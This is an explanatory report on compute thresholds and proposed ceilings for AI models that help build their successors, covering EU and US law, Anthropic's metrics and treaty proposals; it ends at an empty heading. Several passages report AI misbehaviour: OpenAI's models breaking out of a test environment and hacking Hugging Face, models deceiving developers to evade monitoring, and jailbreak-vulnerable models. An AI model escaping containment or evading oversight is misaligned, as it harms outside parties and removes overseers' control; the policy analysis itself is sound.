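# Capacity limits on AI systems that help build their successors

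## What a capacity limit is and how AI now helps build AI

A capacity limit is a rule that uses a measurable quantity to bound how capable an AI model, or a whole research effort, can become. The quantity might be the computation used to train a model, the total computing power a company runs, the size of the model, the range of patterns the model could represent in principle, or its error at predicting text. All of these are proxies for how dangerous a model is, which nobody can measure directly. But a regulator can write a number of arithmetic operations into a law, and a company can check whether it has exceeded that number.

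The people who first proposed such rules assumed that human researchers build the models, which is becoming outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the Claude and ChatGPT models, both reported in 2026 that their staff now hand a growing share of coding and experimental work to AI. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a repeating loop in which AI systems improve their successors. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wants to prevent that loop from running without human oversight, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one kind of capacity limit as a possible way to do so.

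### Parameters, training and compute

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software uses them to compute how likely each token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a piece of text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held back from training, and lower is better. In post-training, the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and to act as an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which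 the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behavior behind outputs that score well. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference.

All of this requires arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer spends on training it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

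For pretraining there is a standard approximation that needs only two facts about the model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those N has to be the number actually in use.)

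Take a model with a hundred billion parameters, trained on fifteen trillion tokens:

C = 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

At the A100's rated speed, that comes to about 48,000 chip-weeks, or 4,000 chips running for twelve weeks. Real training runs fall well short of that speed. At 40% of it, the same twelve-week run takes 10,000 chips.

Training compute can be estimated in two independent ways, from the model's design or from the hardware, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators. A developer can estimate it before the run begins. A cloud provider can check it afterwards without learning anything about the model's architecture or data, which Heim and Koessler see as a considerable advantage over measures that require access to the model.

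The rest of the appeal comes from scaling laws, which are patterns found by experiment. As developers add training compute and divide it sensibly between more parameters and more data, loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks, so compute came to look like a way to limit capability, since an outsider could count it and a developer could not use less of it without getting a weaker model.

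Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds, but they acknowledge that the case for them rests on three imperfect correlations: between compute and loss, between loss and capabilities, and between capabilities and risk. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly while loss declines gradually. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until researchers scaled them up further. Heim and Koessler also note that less compute means a weaker model only for a given architecture and training algorithm.

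### Triggers, ceilings, inputs and results

The same number can serve as a trigger threshold or a ceiling. A trigger threshold is a level above which duties begin, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities, but training remains lawful. The compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act are trigger thresholds. A ceiling is a level above which the activity is forbidden.

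The difference matters when the number is a poor guide to danger. If a harmless model lands above it, a trigger makes the developer run some tests and complete some paperwork, while a ceiling stops the model from being built. If a dangerous model lands below it, both rules fail, but the ceiling's failure is probably worse because people will have relied on it to keep them safe. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude measures should go with light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, definitive requirements need better measures. They would use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base most decisions about safeguards on that closer look. Their argument supports triggers. A case for a compute ceiling needs a further argument, either that compute is a better measure than Heim and Koessler think or that the danger is great enough to justify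 a blunt rule.

A ceiling can be temporary. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

Pachocki's proposal also differs from a compute rule because it measures results, such as loss and test scores, rather than inputs, such as compute and model size. A rule on inputs can apply before training starts, and outsiders can check it with little access to the model. But it doesn't account for how skillfully the developer uses those inputs, so a developer who finds a better training method gets a stronger model under the same cap.

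A rule based on results captures that improvement, which is the main reason to want one. But the measurement comes late, since nobody knows a model's score for certain until there is a model to test, and developers have some control over the score. Heim and Koessler point out that a company could hold down its result on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. A rule based on loss would also miss whatever reinforcement learning adds, because loss describes the model as it is at the end of pretraining.

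### What models contribute to their successors

AI's most visible contribution is code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

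Models also run experiments. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the figure of 52 is not a forecast for real training runs. It is more useful for comparing Claude models with each other and with a skilled person.

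Developers also train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The practice is established enough for the EU's AI Act to mention it. A recital that Heim and Koessler quote lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities whose computation belongs in the training total. The formula C = 6ND leaves that computation out because generating text is inference.

Proposing new methods matters most for a capacity limit, but there is less evidence that AI can do it. In one Anthropic project, agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800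 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

A second Anthropic study tested judgment about individual next steps in research. It used 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the human researcher had gone off on a detour. Claude models were shown the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the human's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time. This suggests that models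 had become useful as a check on researchers who were going astray, but were still some way from replacing researchers who were on track.

OpenAI's account is similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though a day of an agent's work is not necessarily worth a day of a researcher's. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) examines this figure. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents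 did well at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks about inference. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Anthropic's measurements of September 2026

On September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, Anthropic published three measurements that it wants other companies to adopt. The measurements, described in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its compute. The values below come from 杨's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

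| Measurement | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI research in which "AI leads" | about 26% (under 1% in February) | August 2026 |
| AI research in which AI at least "collaborates" | over 90% | August 2026 |
| AI research in which AI is fully autonomous | none of the work measured | August 2026 |
| Agents at work at the same time | about 30,000 | August 2026 |
| Agent decisions that monitoring blocked | about 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 | August 2026 |
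| Research compute spent on safety | about 6% | July 13–20, 2026 |
| The same share, within AI-driven research only | about 12% | July 13–20, 2026 |

The grades in the first rows follow a scale from the research group Epoch AI. "AI leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and it fits with other evidence. For example, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as a year before.

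The oversight figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions, so a rate of 1 in 47,000 means that its monitors stopped more than 21,000 of them. The rate measures how often the monitors intervened, not how often agents made errors or acted dangerously, and it would also be low if the monitors missed most of the problems.

Compute allocation is the metric most directly relevant to capacity limits. Anthropic says it tracks this because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and so could become an important lever in any coordinated slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). For a limit, though, total compute would matter more than the split between safety and everything else. The 30,000 agents also matter because they run on inference, which a rule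 that counts only the FLOP in a training run does not cover.

Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor unaided, has not happened and is not inevitable. If it did happen, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on either how much compute is available or how quickly AI systems discover more efficient ways to train and run models. A cap on compute restrains only the first. AI systems can also weaken capacity limits before they are fully autonomous. An agent that makes training code run faster gets more FLOP out of each chip, which weakens a limit on the number of chips. An agent that finds a better learning algorithm gets a lower loss out of each FLOP, which weakens a limit on training compute. Heim and Koessler could treat the architecture and the algorithm as given, at least over the short run, because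 people improved them gradually. Every capacity limit relies on a similarly stable link between the quantity it restricts and the capability it is meant to contain. The systems under the limit are now doing work that can change that link, so it is unclear whether any such limit can hold.

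## Training-compute thresholds in current law

Under every compute threshold now in law, a developer that crosses it must notify, test, document or report, but none of the laws below forbids training a model of any size. The common thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. Running at 40% of their rated speed for twelve weeks, about 11,000 A100 chips would reach the European threshold and about 110,000 would reach the American one, though newer chips are several times faster.

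| Rule | Line | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the line, unless it rebuts the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Any developer above the line, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Any company above the line | Revoked in January 2025 |

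### The European presumption

The AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's abilities. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, especially before the model exists, Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

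A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that a model will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware against intruders.

Article 52 lets the provider contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the Commission rejects its arguments as too weak. A company whose expensive training run produced a disappointing model would probably have the best case, since it could use test results to show how far the model falls short of the leading models.

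The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size and training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The threshold is therefore a default that the Commission or the developer can try to overturn, so the European rule depends less on compute being a good proxy than it first appears. The Commission can also change the number, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a survey of compute rules published in September, still listed it as 10^25 and in force.

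### The American rules

The United States became the first country to set a compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate rule covered large computing clusters, including those not used for training. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

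California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As the National Law Review summarizes it, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training one. The most demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

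Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standard for these documents.

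*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the expertise about frontier models, and a premature rule could lock in a bad policy. The law therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have let large developers train a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but barred them from deploying it. It also covered some models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

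Under the amended act, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), it would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

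### The case for a filter

A regulator has to pick a handful of models out of thousands, preferably before anyone has released them. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best tool available for this, though they concede that other measures track risk better. Tests of a model's capabilities measure something closer to what a regulator cares about, but the results arrive late and the tests are expensive to run well. Estimating risk is harder still. The number of users is a good indicator of how far a failure would spread, but nobody knows it before release. Training compute is available early and is inexpensive to calculate.

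Training compute also correlates with spending. A university department or a small company can't afford 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level leaves them out without a written exemption. Developers also can't easily do without compute, at least while training methods stay the same.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to give regulators a view of the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, and to make companies spend enough on understanding those models. They would also allow precautionary safeguards to depend on compute, as long as a developer can drop the safeguards once closer study shows they are unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reaches much the same view. It also suggests that in a lawsuit over harm done by a model, a court could treat the amount of training compute as one indication of whether the developer should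 have foreseen the harm.

The threshold has to be low enough to catch dangerous models but high enough that officials don't spend their time on harmless ones. Heim and Koessler think the right threshold could rise or fall over time. They see better training methods as a reason to lower it, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. They would see a reason to raise it if experience shows that models of a certain size are fairly safe, and another in the growing number of small companies that will be able to afford such models.

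### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to be wrong at the start and become less accurate over time.

One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within a year, several much smaller models outperformed it, including Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Hooker compares the models by size, while the legal thresholds are in operations, but the example also holds for compute as estimated by the formula C = 6ND. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23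 FLOP, less than a fifth as much.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A legislator who wanted to set a threshold just below the point where models learn arithmetic could not have known beforehand where to put it, and the same is presumably true of more dangerous skills.

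After training, a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Ansari describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses extra inference to match one trained with 10^26. None of the thresholds in Ansari's survey imposes any duty related to inference.

As part of her remedy, Hooker would define the threshold relative to other current models, so that it changes as the field advances, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Her position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the tone of the debate suggests, since they also want to update the threshold and add other measures.

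Defenders of the thresholds reply that Hooker misunderstands their purpose, since the laws use them only to select models for closer scrutiny, not to declare those models dangerous. LawAI, a legal research institute, made the same argument to the group that drafted California's AI policy report. It recommended compute as the initial filter and capability tests as a promising complement.

The reply addresses the concern about harmless models above the threshold, but not the one about dangerous models below it. Models below the threshold never reach the second stage, so even very good tests there can't catch the dangerous ones. The threshold can therefore send some harmless models on for testing, as long as it reliably includes the dangerous ones.

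### How many models each line will capture

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models the existing thresholds would capture by projecting how much compute developers would devote to training and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. They expect 103 to 306 models to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to have passed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year, so an office that can handle the first year's notifications may be overwhelmed by the fourth.

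A relative threshold would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In one median forecast, it would cover only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Lowering the threshold tenfold, from the American number to the European one, only roughly doubles the number of models covered, so a regulator could reasonably choose the more cautious number. But the forecast is based on compute alone, so it doesn't show whether the most capable models would be among those covered. Hooker objects that they may not be.

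### What Anthropic disclosed on December 4

Until the end of 2026 that worry was hard to test at the frontier, because the leading companies kept their training compute secret. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that some used much less. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed, and that recent gains came largely from better algorithms. He acknowledged that disclosing this would somewhat hurt Anthropic competitively, but said the matter had become too important to keep secret.

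*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training. Developers can spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been much less surprising.

However, Anthropic gave no total for any individual model, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that several of the mid-sized Opus models used less. Anthropic also did not explain how it counted. A total depends on choices such as whether to include the computation for synthetic data. A simple count also treats low-precision and high-precision operations alike, although a chip performs low-precision ones faster. A different counting method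 could put a model near the threshold on the other side of it.

Even with those gaps, the disclosure counts against the 10^26 line. SB 53 was plainly meant to cover Anthropic, and it probably does, since a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training one model above the line. But most of the law's duties concern frontier models. When Anthropic releases a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for it, even if it is among the most capable models in the world. Anthropic may publish one anyway, but the law was supposed to reduce the public's reliance on companies' goodwill.

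The European threshold covers more models because it is lower. A Claude model would have to be trained with less than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's 10^26, to fall below it, and the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it.

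The disclosure also casts doubt on the usefulness of forecasts like Kumar and Manning's, even if they correctly predict how many models will pass 10^26. If an efficient developer can keep a leading model below the threshold while a less efficient one crosses it with a mediocre model, which models the law captures depends partly on how efficiently developers train. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is broadly sympathetic to SB 53, had already warned that a static threshold would miss new models and keep flagging old, inefficient ones.

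Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Whether Anthropic's figures contradict them depends on how quickly efficiency improved. Either way, SB 53 was less than a year old when Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models were below the law's compute threshold.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the line

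Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large AI developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company does not know their figures but believes it trains more efficiently, and a developer that needs more compute for the same result is more likely to be above 10^26 already.

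A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would bind it more tightly than its rivals, although it is also advertising how efficient its training is. The proposal would place little burden on everyone else. By Kumar and Manning's numbers, it would roughly double the number of models covered, and restricting it to large developers would exclude some of those.

It would not catch everything. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's line, even though the US government's AI testing center had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable American models. (Hijacking means tricking an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety training.) DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built those models, uses 37 billion parameters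 for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the proposed threshold. Later training added to the total, but would have had to triple it to reach the threshold. If a legislature used compute alone, a threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover many models that raise no concern.

McCandlish does not consider the lower number sufficient either. McCandlish argues that regulation should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, because capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

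### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although it looked like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is for. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

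McCandlish says the incident was out of scope because of reliance on the training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. If so, the problem extends beyond Anthropic, because OpenAI must also have had a model below that threshold that could break into another company's systems.

A second possible obstacle is that SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage could easily fall outside this definition, however much compute went into the model. In that case, lowering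 the threshold to 10^25 would have brought the models under the law, but the law still would not have required a report of the incident.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the same case and concludes that the Act's reporting duty also has key limitations. LawAI argues that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

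The incident did change the debate in California. In September, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and the state published the results on November 18. Four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, advised the agency that wrote the report. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the report's recommendations. The state would write baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.

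The review also proposes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. This would go well beyond SB 53, which sets no such cap. Most of the review's recommendations need legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January.

### Models that build other models

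None of the current laws sets a different training-compute threshold for models that developers use to build other models, so a model that designs its successor's training method is subject to the same thresholds as one that writes poems.

The EU comes closest to recognizing the difference. A recital to the AI Act (a non-binding explanatory passage) lists models "training other models" among the sources of systemic risk, so a provider whose model is above the threshold should consider that risk in its assessment. Companies that follow the Act's voluntary code of practice are also expected to consider a model's ability to automate AI research. But neither document lowers the threshold for a model with that ability. The Commission could in principle designate such a model below 10^25 floating-point operations because of its autonomy and capabilities, though it would first need to know that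 the model exists.

The EU AI Act is hardest to apply to a model that never leaves the company. Its duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A recital also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Ansari cites legal work by Matteo Pistillo finding that the Act does apply to internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions. How regulators would enforce those duties inside a company is still unsettled.

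California's law is clearer about internal use. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk to cover a developer's own development, storage and use of a frontier model as well as deployment. Large developers must address internal use in their published frameworks, including the danger that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months by default. A company that runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model as researchers should therefore have to assess the risk and report its findings to the state.

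That duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the model doing the research was trained with less, as most of the Claude models of 2026 were, the company does not have to send California a summary about it, however many copies it runs and however much they improve the next model, because inference does not count toward a model's training compute. The successor may exceed the threshold and trigger the duties, but by then the research that the state might have wanted to know about is finished.

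Bills in Congress and California would address recursive self-improvement directly. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, Hashim and colleagues report. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

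## Proposed ceilings on training runs and total computing power

Some AI safety researchers want to go further than any of these laws by forbidding training above a certain amount of compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but that nobody can reliably predict this. They accept a blunt rule because they think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone, and they regard even a 10% chance of that as unacceptable.

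Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why the ban would apply to training and not just to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, so a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

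### Four proposals

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show the coalition its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

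Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone training in secret on that much hardware could therefore evade the monitoring, but breaking the ban at 10^24 FLOP would be impractical.

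*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running models. Developers would have to report the compute used to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Enforcement would rely partly on hardware that stops large clusters from computing without regular permission from a remote authority.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of hardware restrictions, chip tracking and export controls that governments could use to stop training above a chosen threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the pause button's ceiling as 10^25 FLOP. However, the 2025 paper gives that number only as an example of an initial ceiling, and one that would trigger closer scrutiny, so it is much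 less firm than the other proposed ceilings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also includes *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, which proposes ceilings of 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre describes it as a more centralized plan, in which all frontier development would go through a single international body. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will.

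| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on speed above | Monitoring, reporting or licensing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training of existing models) | none | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (as an example) | none | none |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |

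### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

The figures 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP are too far apart to be estimates of the same thing. On hardware that performs 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s, the smaller run takes less than three hours and the larger takes 116 days.

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research, but they don't think anyone knows how much compute that takes. They therefore set the limit at 10^24 floating-point operations, slightly below the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level, and DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times as much. They did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent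 for setting a limit below what already exists.

Aguirre's ceiling has a narrower purpose, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Aguirre thinks a compute limit is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can act on its own and match top human experts in every field, unless the limit is quite low. For AGI, Aguirre relies mainly on licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. When Aguirre proposed the ceiling in March 2025, no model had used that much compute, so no company would have had to give anything up.

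The two proposals also count compute differently. Aguirre's total includes the compute used to prepare the data and, for a model trained on another model's outputs, the compute used to train that other model. It leaves out compute used on trial models that people looked at and discarded.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the higher ceiling, 10^27, is too high. It would have allowed most of that year's Claude models with at least a tenfold margin, although Aguirre's broader count would use up some of that margin. By August, AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A ceiling of 10^24 would almost certainly have stopped those models. Any ceiling has to be chosen without knowing where the danger starts, and this one would also have stopped dozens of older models that have caused no catastrophe.

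### Restrictions on algorithmic research

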